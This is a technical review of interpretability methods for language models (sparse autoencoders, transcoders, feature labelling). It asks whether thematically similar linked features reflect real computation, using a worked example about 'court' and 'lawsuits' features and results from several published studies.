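# Thematic similarity between linked features in neural network interpretability

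## Features, labels and the links between them

Mechanistic interpretability uses a neural network's weights and activations to work out how it arrives at its output. For language models, much of the field now works with features, which are learned components of the model's activations. Each feature is active on a small share of text, and that text often has something recognisable in common. Researchers give each feature a short label, then draw links from features in earlier layers to features in later ones to trace how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. Linked features often share a theme. For example, an early feature may be labelled "the word 'court'" and a later one "lawsuits". Sometimes the model does build the later feature out of the earlier one, but the same pair of labels can also appear when removing the earlier feature would not change how the later one behaves, so the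 labels alone cannot show which is the case.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position in the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

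x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes the vector at each position separately. Each adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the token's embedding plus everything the layers below have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and say that a component "reads from" it and "writes to" it. Whatever layer 2 writes is still present at layer 9 unless a layer in between cancels it.

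The model has more things to represent than the residual stream has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. As a result, a single neuron tends to fire on several unrelated subjects, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the standard form, which in column notation is:

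z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation at one place in the model. The encoder matrix W_enc, with its bias b_enc, gives every feature a score, and the function σ turns these scores into the feature activations z, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder matrix W_dec multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give x̂, which should be close to x. The set of features learned at one place is called a dictionary.

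Several rules can serve as σ. A ReLU keeps every positive score, a JumpReLU keeps each score above its feature's own threshold, and a TopK rule keeps the k largest scores. The public TopK dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position, according to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026). Under a TopK rule, a feature can fall to zero because other features scored higher, even if its own score didn't change.

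A feature therefore has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone. Liu and Deng treat it as both directions, on the grounds that reading (encoding) and writing (decoding) are different operations and either can be interpretable without the other. The distinction matters for links between layers, which should run from the upstream feature's decoder direction to the downstream feature's encoder direction.

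A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input closely while keeping few features active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write the usual objective as the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty λΩ(z) on activity. This objective doesn't reward a feature for having a meaning, and it doesn't refer to any other layer. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, see the lack of reference to other layers as the reason it is hard to follow a feature's contribution through the network. Two dictionaries trained at neighbouring layers describe related vectors separately, and researchers have to add any link between them afterwards.

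The descriptions are also incomplete. Li found that the Pythia-70M dictionaries at layers 3 and 4 left 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained. Some of what passes from one layer to the next is in this unexplained part, so no feature or label captures it.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reconstruct its own input. Its training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where x is the MLP's input and TC(x) is the transcoder's output. An SAE feature therefore describes something present in the residual stream at one point, while a transcoder feature represents part of the MLP's computation.

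Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders because it is hard to describe how SAE features on either side of an MLP are connected across all inputs. One feature influences the other through many nonlinear neurons, and the strength of that influence changes with the input. In their example, an experiment on one prompt may show that an early feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is active on other prompts where the later one is not. Between two transcoder features at the same token, the direct contribution is the product of the upstream feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, and the dot product of its decoder direction with the downstream encoder direction, which is the same for every prompt. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found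 a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so the transcoder features were no harder to interpret.

The cross-layer transcoder goes a step further. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work at the AI company Anthropic, gave each feature one encoder, at its own layer, and a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is then a sum over all the layers up to it:

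ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) z(k), for k from 1 to ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths between features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it hides some interactions. With the ordinary transcoders, they could also see Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the general problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step links that produces the right output but misrepresents how the model computes it, and common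 sparsity penalties favor this replacement. The choice of transcoder therefore partly determines which links there are to interpret.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features as numbered entries with no names. The usual way to name a feature is to run the model over a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and keep the snippets where it is highest. A second language model then receives those snippets, with the most strongly activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they share. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. People also label features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues generally found these labels more reliable. For the abstract features in the middle of a model, they also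 considered the output tokens a feature promotes and the other features it connects to.

A label written from a feature's top-activating text summarizes where the feature activates most strongly. It leaves out weaker activations and the feature's effect on the model's computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard such a label as a hypothesis that is poorly supported until someone has tested it on texts that weren't used to write it.

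Such labels can vary a lot even when the feature barely changes. Balcells and colleagues found a chain in GPT-2 small in which a feature for panic recurs in each of the first six layers. Its activations correlate at 0.96 or higher from one layer to the next, so it is nearly the same feature throughout. Its labels, however, include "Terms related to panic and anxiety" at layer 0, "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4. Judging by the labels alone, a reader would think the feature narrowed from a theme to a single word and then widened to a different theme.

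### Five meanings of a link

The word "link" covers at least five different findings about an upstream and a downstream feature:

- Co-activation: the two features tend to be active on the same tokens, and strongly active on the same ones.
- Similar decoder directions: the two features write nearly the same direction into the model's activations.
- A fitted regression weight: a statistical model that predicts later activations from earlier ones gives the upstream feature a sizeable coefficient for the downstream one.
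- A virtual weight: one unit of the upstream feature directly raises or lowers the downstream feature's encoder score by an amount computed from the weights on the path between them.
- An ablation effect: the downstream feature's activation changes when a researcher sets the upstream feature to zero and runs the rest of the model.

A diagram will draw all five kinds of link as the same arrow. Co-activation and decoder similarity are symmetric measures, so the arrow's direction comes only from the order of the layers. Regression does little more to establish direction. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) learns weights between SAE features at successive layers, but fixes the direction from earlier to later in advance. Virtual weights follow a real path through the model, but can be large for two features that are never active together. Ablation is the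 only one of the five that changes something inside the model and observes the effect.

Measures of the link between two features can disagree. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, for dictionaries at the same layer, decoder similarity and co-activation do not constrain each other. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) add in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that similar decoder directions do not show whether one feature changes the other at all.

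### One pair of features, four explanations

This report uses an invented pair of features as its running example. The upstream feature, U, is active on the word "court", whether the text is about an appeal, a tennis match or Louis XIV. The downstream feature, D, is active on text about lawsuits, including sentences that don't contain the word "court", such as "the plaintiffs settled for an undisclosed sum". A tool has drawn a link from U to D, and the question is why the two features resemble each other.

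The model may compute D from U. In that case, U writes a direction that D's encoder reads, and setting U to zero should lower D's activation on a sentence like "the court dismissed the claim". U is also active on tennis courts, so D would need something else to keep it inactive there. Balcells and colleagues found a pair that looks like this, with a layer-2 feature active on "evidence" in trials, economics and science, and a layer-4 feature active on "evidence" in court. They linked the two features by co-activation, which suggests that the model computes one from the other but doesn't establish it.

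D may instead be a copy of U. The residual stream carries a direction forward unless a later layer cancels it, so a dictionary trained on a later layer will often contain a second entry for the same direction, as with "panic". Setting U to zero would lower D in this case too, so the texts without "court" are the better test, because a plain copy should be inactive on them. A copy could still get the label "lawsuits" if most of its top-activating snippets happened to be legal news.

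Estimates of how common copies are depend on the counting method. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that most residual-stream features change little between layers. Balcells and colleagues, who required a correlation of at least 0.95, found that more than half the features in GPT-2 small had no counterpart in the next layer, rising to 80% late in the model. The strict threshold probably explains much of the difference between the two findings.

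In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted a linear map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at a later layer, for the same token, and measured how well it predicted each later feature. It predicted many features almost perfectly when the layers were close together, but generally fewer as the gap grew. A good prediction suggests that the stream carried the feature forward, while a poor one suggests that later layers computed it afresh. However, the method cannot distinguish a carried feature from a linear mixture of several earlier ones, so it does not cleanly separate copying from computing.

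A third possibility is that the word itself drives both features. The embedding of "court" can remain in the residual stream until D reads it, or it can reach D through features other than U. U and D are then active on many of the same tokens, so any measure of co-activation will link them, but setting U to zero does not change D. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features could fire through unrelated mechanisms. They think it more plausible that the upstream feature contributes to the downstream one, and their ablations give some support for this, but the correlation between two features only weakly predicted how much one affected the other.

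Labels may also be so broad that they would match anyway. If the labelling model had called both features "legal matters", we would learn little from the match, because a large dictionary may hold hundreds of features that fit that description. Liu and Deng observe that automatic descriptions are often just broad summaries of text that occurs together. When a researcher labels a feature by hand and consults its neighbours to do so, as Ameisen and colleagues sometimes did, part of the resemblance between the linked features' labels comes from the link itself.

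These explanations can be true at the same time. D might get a little of its input from U and much more from features for "plaintiff" and "sued", with labels vague enough to cover all of these features.

### What rests on reading links correctly

A circuit explanation is a chain of such links meant to explain how the model produced a given output. Researchers currently build these explanations mainly with attribution graphs, which map how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output on one prompt. On Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint effort by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind to replicate and extend this work. Researchers have also applied it to models that take images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Google's Gemma 3 and had human experts group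 features with similar functions into single nodes. This grouping relies on people's judgement of what features have in common, and a wrong judgement puts a step in the diagram that the model does not take.

Errors about how features are linked matter more in an audit, because someone acts on the result. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier meant to recognise professions from biographies, in a setting where gender perfectly predicted profession. They found the features with the largest estimated causal effect on the classifier's output, had a person judge which were irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero, which made the classifier generalise better. An auditor who instead chose features by theme might remove feature U to stop a model from using feature D. If the two had only the word "court" in common, the model would still use D,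 but the auditor would record the problem as fixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scale of evidence for claims about a feature's role in a mechanism. They rate co-activation as weak evidence and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate. For anything stronger, they ask for controls on reconstruction error and tests of other routes through the model.

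## How a downstream feature combines several upstream features

A downstream feature can cover a whole subject even when each of its upstream features is active on only one word. The model then computes the broad feature from the narrow ones using little more than addition and a threshold. The same arithmetic can produce a downstream feature that is narrower than its inputs, so a feature's depth in the network does not reliably indicate how broad it is.

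### A weighted sum and a cut-off

In the simplest case, the upstream and downstream features are at the same token and nothing nonlinear lies between them. The downstream feature's score is then:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Each a is the activation of one upstream feature, each w is the virtual weight between that feature and the downstream one, and b is the downstream feature's bias. A ReLU sets any negative score to zero. The upstream dictionaries' reconstruction error also contributes to the score, but the example below omits it.

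Suppose D, the lawsuits feature, has three upstream features: U for "court", and two others for "plaintiff" and "sued". Each has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 when its word is present, so each word present adds 2 to D's score. The bias then determines how many of the words must be present for D to activate.

| Upstream features active | Weighted sum | D's activation, bias −1 | D's activation, bias −3 |
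|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Three | 6 | 5 | 3 |

With a bias of −1, any one of the words activates D, so D detects a list of words and is active even on "court" in a report from Wimbledon. With a bias of −3, D is inactive on the tennis report but active on "the plaintiff sued", which doesn't contain "court". Activating D now takes more than one of the words, but no particular word is necessary, which is roughly what people mean when they say that a feature tracks a theme.

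This second version of D responds to more words than U does, but to fewer of the texts in which "court" appears. A claim that later features are "more general" could mean that they respond to more words or that they respond to a given word in more contexts, and evidence for one does not support the other.

Real features are less regular than those in the table. Activations vary from text to text, and if U reached 7 on some sentence, it would add 3.5, enough to activate D by itself even with a bias of −3. Weights can also be negative. If D had a fourth upstream feature, for tennis, with a weight of −0.5, then even the version with a bias of −1 would stay inactive on text about a tennis court (2 − 2 − 1 = −1). It would still be active on a story about a tennis player who sued a club and won in court (4 − 2 − 1 = 1).

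In the same example, with a bias of −1 and all three words present, ablating U by setting it to zero lowers D from 5 to 3. A researcher who recorded only whether D was active would miss this dependence. D can also be active on sentences without "court" and still depend on U in sentences that contain it. So a downstream feature's activity on texts that lack the upstream feature's word is not, by itself, evidence against a computational link between the two features.

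### Bringing in words from other positions

"Court", "plaintiff" and "sued" are separate tokens, so their features are active at different positions in the text. The model can only add these features once attention has brought them to the same position. At each position, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones. It passes the vectors at those positions through a fixed linear map, then adds up the results in proportion to the weights.

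*Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a formula for how much an earlier token contributes to a transcoder feature through one head. It multiplies the attention weight between the two positions by the degree to which the earlier token's vector, once the head has mapped it, points along the feature's encoder direction. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, go one step further and write the earlier vector as a sum of features, which gives each upstream feature a term of its own:

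contribution = attention weight × upstream activation × weight through the head

If a head puts half its attention on "plaintiffs", where the "plaintiff" feature has an activation of 4, and the weight through the head is 1, the contribution is 2, as in the table. D can therefore be active at "sum" in "the plaintiffs settled for an undisclosed sum", although "sum" is not a legal term. This complicates labelling, because a feature may be most active at a different token from the one that supplied its input.

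In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the link between two SAE features at adjacent layers into what attention carries, what the MLP computes and what the residual stream passes along. If the features are at different positions, attention carries the whole link.

Attention also lets a feature influence D without adding to D's score, by changing where a head attends. Kamath and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier attribution graph showed a strong link from the "Sally" features to the output, but it treated the attention weights as given, so it could not explain why the model attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads respond to names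 in general, and also to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the attention calculation in 3–10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

Features with this kind of role may be common. Liu and Deng searched for features that would make an attention head in the next layer put more than 95% of its attention on just ten other features. On average, 53.82% of features in Google's Gemma-2-9B met this criterion for at least one head, but only 9.75% did in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Removing such a feature typically changed the head's attention pattern around 100 times as much as removing a control feature from the same layer. A feature like this could matter a lot to D without having a legal theme, so a search for upstream features by subject would miss it.

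Because the attention weights at each position add up to 1, one word can also draw attention away from another. Friedman and colleagues found a GPT-2 small feature that is active towards the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it takes attention from "://" and suppresses the feature. To test this kind of rule, they took texts that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of a word that should compete for attention. The feature's average activation fell as they added more copies. Their figures for how many features have such a competitor range from over a quarter to a majority. They also found counting features, including one whose activation tends to rise as "games" appears more often. Both kinds of rule are hard to see in the snippets used to produce a label, because those snippets show what activates a feature but not what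 suppresses it.

Most of the features in that work fit a simpler pattern: they are active when one kind of token appears earlier and another kind appears now. One first-layer feature needs only a single such rule, "If" followed later by "then". Others need a list, and around 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of features well. Features in later layers generally needed more rules and still fitted less well. The test was fairly lenient, since the rules only had to separate each feature's 100 strongest examples from 100 random texts on which it was inactive, and random texts seldom come close to activating a feature. The result still matters for interpreting themes, because almost any labelling model would label a feature that responds to any of 100 legal phrases "lawsuits", though the head computes something closer to a long version of the list detector with a bias of −1.

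### Early attempts to find the weights

The first attempts to recover sums of upstream features from a real model used regression. In 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations before and after the MLPs in Pythia-70M, then fitted a linear map that predicts the downstream features' activations from the upstream ones. A penalty on the size of the weights kept most of them at or near zero, so each downstream feature depended mainly on a few upstream features.

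One feature in layer 1 was fitted as 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old" and 0.10 times one for "young". It was active on all three words, about half as strongly on "young" as on "former". The researchers described it as a weighted OR. A person would probably label it "age or past status", a theme that none of the three inputs has alone, but given the fitted weights, the feature may only be responding to a list of words.

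Another feature used a negative weight. It was active on words like "said" when no quotation came before them, and its formula was 0.68 times one "said" feature minus 0.21 times a feature for "said" shortly after a quotation. The second feature would have to be more than three times as active as the first to cancel it completely. The first feature was already active almost entirely on cases without a quotation, so the subtraction probably just removed the few cases with one.

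The researchers compared each feature's error under the linear map with its error under a small neural network, and counted the feature as linear if the difference was below 0.001 after scaling. In layer 1, 78% of features counted as linear, and the share rose with each layer to 99.1% in layer 5. The researchers called the cut-off "sort of arbitrary". The percentages should also be read with caution because each feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so its average error can be small even if the prediction is poor on the few tokens where it is active. The features that didn't meet the cut-off included some that activate very strongly on the first few tokens of a text and don't correspond to any subject.

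These fits provide little evidence about the "two or more" kind of theme detector. The linear map had no bias and no cut-off, so it could represent weighted lists but not a rule that needs two words together. The researchers tried adding a bias, but it didn't reduce the error. This may mean that few features in this very small model needed one, though an average over thousands of features could easily hide the ones that did. The researchers also stated that their links were correlational. A regression can give "old" a weight because "old" tends to occur alongside whatever the MLP actually uses.

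### Training features to have few inputs

In an ordinary dictionary, each feature is slightly sensitive to many upstream features, and these small effects can add up to a large one. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, tried to prevent this during training. The method gives every virtual weight a learned switch that is either on or off, and penalises the number of switches that are on. Two features are therefore connected either on every text or on none. Cross-layer transcoders replace the MLPs and sparse autoencoders represent the attention outputs, while the attention weights come from the original model.

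Drori trained this system on Pythia-70M with 200 million tokens of text and looked closely at a run in which the typical working feature had about 100 upstream links. To avoid cherry-picking, Drori shows the first working features in each of four dictionaries in layers 2 and 3, along with their strongest upstream links. One feature is active on biographies of notable people, especially the parts about their education. Its closest upstream features are much like it. Features further back respond to words like "university" and "faculty", or to the opening of an encyclopaedia-style entry, such as "Arsenal is a football club". This resembles the lawsuits example, except that some of the inputs concern the type of text rather than its vocabulary.

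Another feature is active on mentions of two or three of something, as in "three apples". One of its strongest upstream features is active on "multi-", "double-" and "twin-". Drori lists this among the links that do not make sense, because the two contexts are related but distinct. The features share the theme of number but not the same words. The model may well use a general signal for "more than one" that both features reflect, but the link could also be a leftover of training, and Drori did not test this by removing the upstream feature. Some other linked features have no apparent theme in common. For example, a feature for tokens that follow the letter "y" has a strong link from one for tokens that follow words like "digital", "visual" and "real".

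A third feature, active on capitalised words after "of", has 169 upstream links, most of them apparently from features for "of" in different contexts. The model presumably needs only one piece of information here, that the previous word was "of", but the dictionary split it across many entries. This problem, known as feature splitting, comes from how dictionaries are trained. As a result, the number of links overstates the range of inputs the feature depends on.

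Drori has good reason to be cautious about the results. Many features died during training, meaning they were never active in the evaluation text, though this also happened in dictionaries trained the standard way. Reconstruction was poor, and errors in the early layers carried over into the later ones. Drori doubts that the links offer much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries would, and expects clear gains only for features with fewer than about 20 links. For thematic links, an especially important design choice is that the switches don't apply to the model's initial activations, which hold the token embeddings, so every feature still receives a direct contribution from the words themselves. The biography feature might get much of its information about "university" that way, and none of that information would appear in its list of upstream features.

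### Features that carry over, combine or narrow

Balcells and colleagues looked for combinations of features in GPT-2 small without fitting any weights. They counted how often features in adjacent layers were active together over 10 million tokens, treating a feature as active on a token if it reached at least 20% of its highest activation. They called an upstream feature necessary if it was active nearly every time the downstream feature was, and sufficient if the downstream feature was active nearly every time the upstream one was.

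Features with exactly two necessary inputs resembled an AND rule. For example, a layer-2 feature for lamb had one upstream layer-1 feature for animals, specifically sheep, and another for the word "Lamb". A feature for Estonia had one upstream feature for places in the Baltic region and another for place names with a focus on Estonia. Features with two sufficient inputs resembled an OR rule. A layer-1 feature for the term "Life" had one upstream feature for organisations with "Life" in their name and another for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". All of these pairs scored at least 0.999.

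The researchers described the relationships as approximate, and even such high scores don't establish an exact AND or OR rule. If both inputs are necessary for the Estonia feature, they are active whenever it is. But an AND rule also requires the Estonia feature to be active whenever both inputs are, and that doesn't follow. In the OR cases, each of the two inputs is sufficient, but something else may also activate the downstream feature. Like other measures of co-activation, these counts can't rule out a shared cause.

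An AND rule makes the downstream feature narrower than its inputs, as with Estonia and the Baltic. Balcells and colleagues also found groups of features that narrow over several layers. Besides the "evidence" features, they report a layer-5 feature active on "special" in several contexts and a layer-7 feature that focuses on "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. These downstream features respond to the same word as the upstream one, but in fewer settings. They say they have no theory of how features specialise in this way. As in the sum in the first example, the downstream feature may have a strong weight from the word feature and a bias that only the right context can overcome. These cases rule out a simple progression from words in early layers to ever broader themes in later ones.

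In many links, the downstream feature is a copy of the upstream one, so it is neither broader nor narrower. Balcells and colleagues set their correlation threshold for copies at 0.95 by judging whether pairs of labels meant the same thing. That is a weak basis, because they also found that the labels could be wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 described one layer-0 feature as "words related to padding or cushioning", but the feature is active on the words "pad" and "pads".

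They also checked what happens to features that have no counterpart in the next layer. If a feature's direction was still in the residual stream but the next dictionary had failed to represent it, the direction should have appeared in that dictionary's reconstruction error. They saw no evidence of this, and suggest that such features may have split or merged with others. A weighted sum would produce merging, but the check doesn't show that merging happened.

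Copies become rarer in the later layers of GPT-2 small, but *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* reports nearly the opposite for Gemma 2 2B. For each active feature, Laptev and colleagues found the most similar feature in the previous layer's residual stream, in the MLP output and in the attention output, then checked which of these three matches were also active. In the first six layers, features often had no active match or matched only the previous residual stream. From about layer 16, more features matched only the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer appeared to come from the MLP alone. An active match requires much less similarity than a correlation of 0.95, so the two findings may be compatible. Still, a thematic link in the late layers of Gemma 2 is more likely than one in the middle layers to be a feature carried forward.

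### How closely features follow words at different depths

If later features tend to represent themes, their weights should line up less and less with individual words. Liu and Deng tested something close to this without using any text. They multiplied each feature's encoder direction by the model's token embeddings to score how strongly each input token should activate the feature. To find which output tokens the feature promotes, they multiplied its decoder direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

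A feature passed if its highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent cluster, meaning that the top ten were similar in spelling and had similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 were concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24.01% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B. In both models the rate was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again towards the end, and the input-side rate followed a similar pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the input-side rate was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the network, while the output-side rate rose from near zero to over 50% in the final layer.

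Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the models' design. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so a direction that matches an input word also matches an output word. Llama-3.1 uses separate matrices, so a direction can match one without matching the other. The distinction is useful for thematic links because a late feature for "lawsuits" may help the model predict legal words, whether or not the model has just read any.

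The shape of these curves is more reliable than their height. The researchers set each cut-off at the median of one chosen layer. When they raised the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the average output-side pass rate in Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5% to 10.0%, but the ranking of the layers hardly changed. The input-side ranking in Gemma-2-2B was less stable.

The test doesn't separate themes from words, so the dip in the middle of Gemma-2 doesn't show that themes are concentrated there. One feature that passed has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens, which is a theme in the ordinary sense. A feature that fails may represent a theme, steer attention or have no clear function.

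Liu and Deng then checked whether the features that passed on the output side affect the model's predictions. In each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B, they took up to 100 of these features, ran the model on the text that activates each one most strongly, and set the feature to zero. For each one, they also zeroed a control feature that had failed all three criteria, was active at the same token, and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length. Zeroing a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The feature that had passed had a larger effect than its control in 88–100% of pairs.

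The decoder projection identifies tokens that a feature influences, but the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. A feature adds its activation times its decoder direction to the residual stream, and the researchers matched only the direction's length. Each tested feature was at its strongest on the chosen text, while its control just had to be active there. The experiment also doesn't test upstream links. As Liu and Deng point out, setting a feature to zero removes what it writes, which can't confirm a claim about which inputs activate it.

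Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for word features by examining the tokens on which each feature is most active. In GPT-2 small, 91% of the features that they classified as responding to a single word were in layer 0. This is only limited evidence that later features are broader, because the definition is strict. A feature's second-highest activation had to be at least 30% below its highest, so one that responded equally to every instance of "court" would fail. The chain of "panic" features that Balcells and colleagues traced through six layers of the same model suggests that word features persist past layer 0. Cho and colleagues also found that single-word features persist across layers more than other features do. In Gemma-2-2B, single-word features were spread more widely over the layers.

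As one would expect, single-word features align less closely with the token embeddings as depth increases. This doesn't show that the features have become thematic, because the model can move information about a word to a new direction. Suppose an early MLP writes a direction r whenever the embedding of "court" is present. A later feature that reads r would be active only on "court", yet its encoder direction could be orthogonal to that embedding. Something similar may happen at the start of the network. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of layer-0 features had no close match in layer 1 by decoder direction, compared with 16.0% between layers 1 and 2. Gemma-2-2B also changed most sharply at the first step. A layer-8 feature that no longer points towards any word's embedding may therefore represent lawsuits in general, or it may still detect the word "court".

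## How training the dictionary favours themes or single words

Two linked features can share a theme because of how their dictionaries divide the model's activations. Legal words tend to occur together, so a dictionary at layer 4 and another at layer 9 may each learn a legal feature. The two will look related even if the model doesn't compute one from the other.

### What training rewards

Two sparse autoencoders that reconstruct activations equally well and keep their features equally sparse get the same training loss, even if later layers use the directions in only one of them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, warns that this kind of method probably finds features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, rather than features of the model, which its computations use. In replies to comments, the researchers agree that transcoders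 are a step in the right direction but think standard transcoders have similar problems.

Much of this structure can come from the text alone. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that dictionaries can get plausible labels even when the language model's weights are random. Such a model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives.

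### Features as topics

A topic model describes each document in a collection as a mixture of themes, called topics. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, generates each word by picking a topic according to the document's own proportions and then picking a word typical of that topic. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) replaces the words with vectors and derives the sparse autoencoder's loss from the resulting model.

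In their model, each topic k has a direction μ_k. An embedding D, which is a single vector for a whole document or image, arises in four steps:

1. Draw the topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives non-negative numbers that add up to 1.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic according to θ, draw a direction from a Gaussian centred on μ_k with covariance Σ_k, and multiply it by a random strength from a Gamma distribution.
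4. Add up the contributions, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ².

The derivation assumes that there are many very small contributions, with ρ going to infinity and the Gamma distribution's shape parameter going to zero while their product approaches a constant κ. It also assumes that Σ_k goes to zero, so every contribution from a topic points exactly along μ_k, and that the topics' total strengths are independent given θ.

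The total strength of the contributions, s, then follows a Gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β. If κ is large, each topic's share of s is close to its proportion in θ, so D = sWθ + noise, where the columns of W are the topic directions. Writing a for sθ gives D = Wa + noise, where a has no negative entries. This is an SAE's decoder, with topics as features and a as their activations.

The maximum a posteriori estimate is the most probable a, given D. Finding it means minimising the negative log of the posterior probability, which is, up to a constant:

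‖D − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ(1 − α_k) log θ_k

The α_k are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution. Setting κ and every α_k to 1 removes the last two terms. Because θ adds up to 1, s equals the sum of the activations, ‖a‖₁. This leaves the usual loss with an L1 penalty:

‖D − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + β‖a‖₁

For TopK dictionaries, Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation with a fixed number of active topics.

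Replacing each topic's share with its proportion in θ requires a large κ, but the final loss requires κ to be 1, and the shares can then be far from θ. The derivation therefore shows that the two methods closely resemble each other, but not that they are identical. It also applies to vectors for whole documents, while the dictionaries in the previous sections describe one token at a time. A vector for a news article mostly has to represent what the article is about, but a vector at the token "court" also has to represent the word itself, and the mathematics allows a "topic" to be that word.

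Girrbach and Akata tested the idea on five text datasets, merging the features into 50 to 500 topics and finding the typical words of each. With 50 topics, a judge model picked out 54.3% of the words that didn't belong, compared with 44.6% for the best rival topic model. Single features may be less coherent than these topics, because each topic combined features with similar typical words.

### Whether thematic features can steer

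Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are thematic components rather than steerable directions. Steering a model means adding a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations to change its output. Their derivation doesn't establish this conclusion, because it describes how the vectors are distributed and leaves out the later layers. A direction can be a common theme in the data and also affect later layers. If their conclusion were right, a thematic link would rarely indicate dependence, because changing U would usually do little to D.

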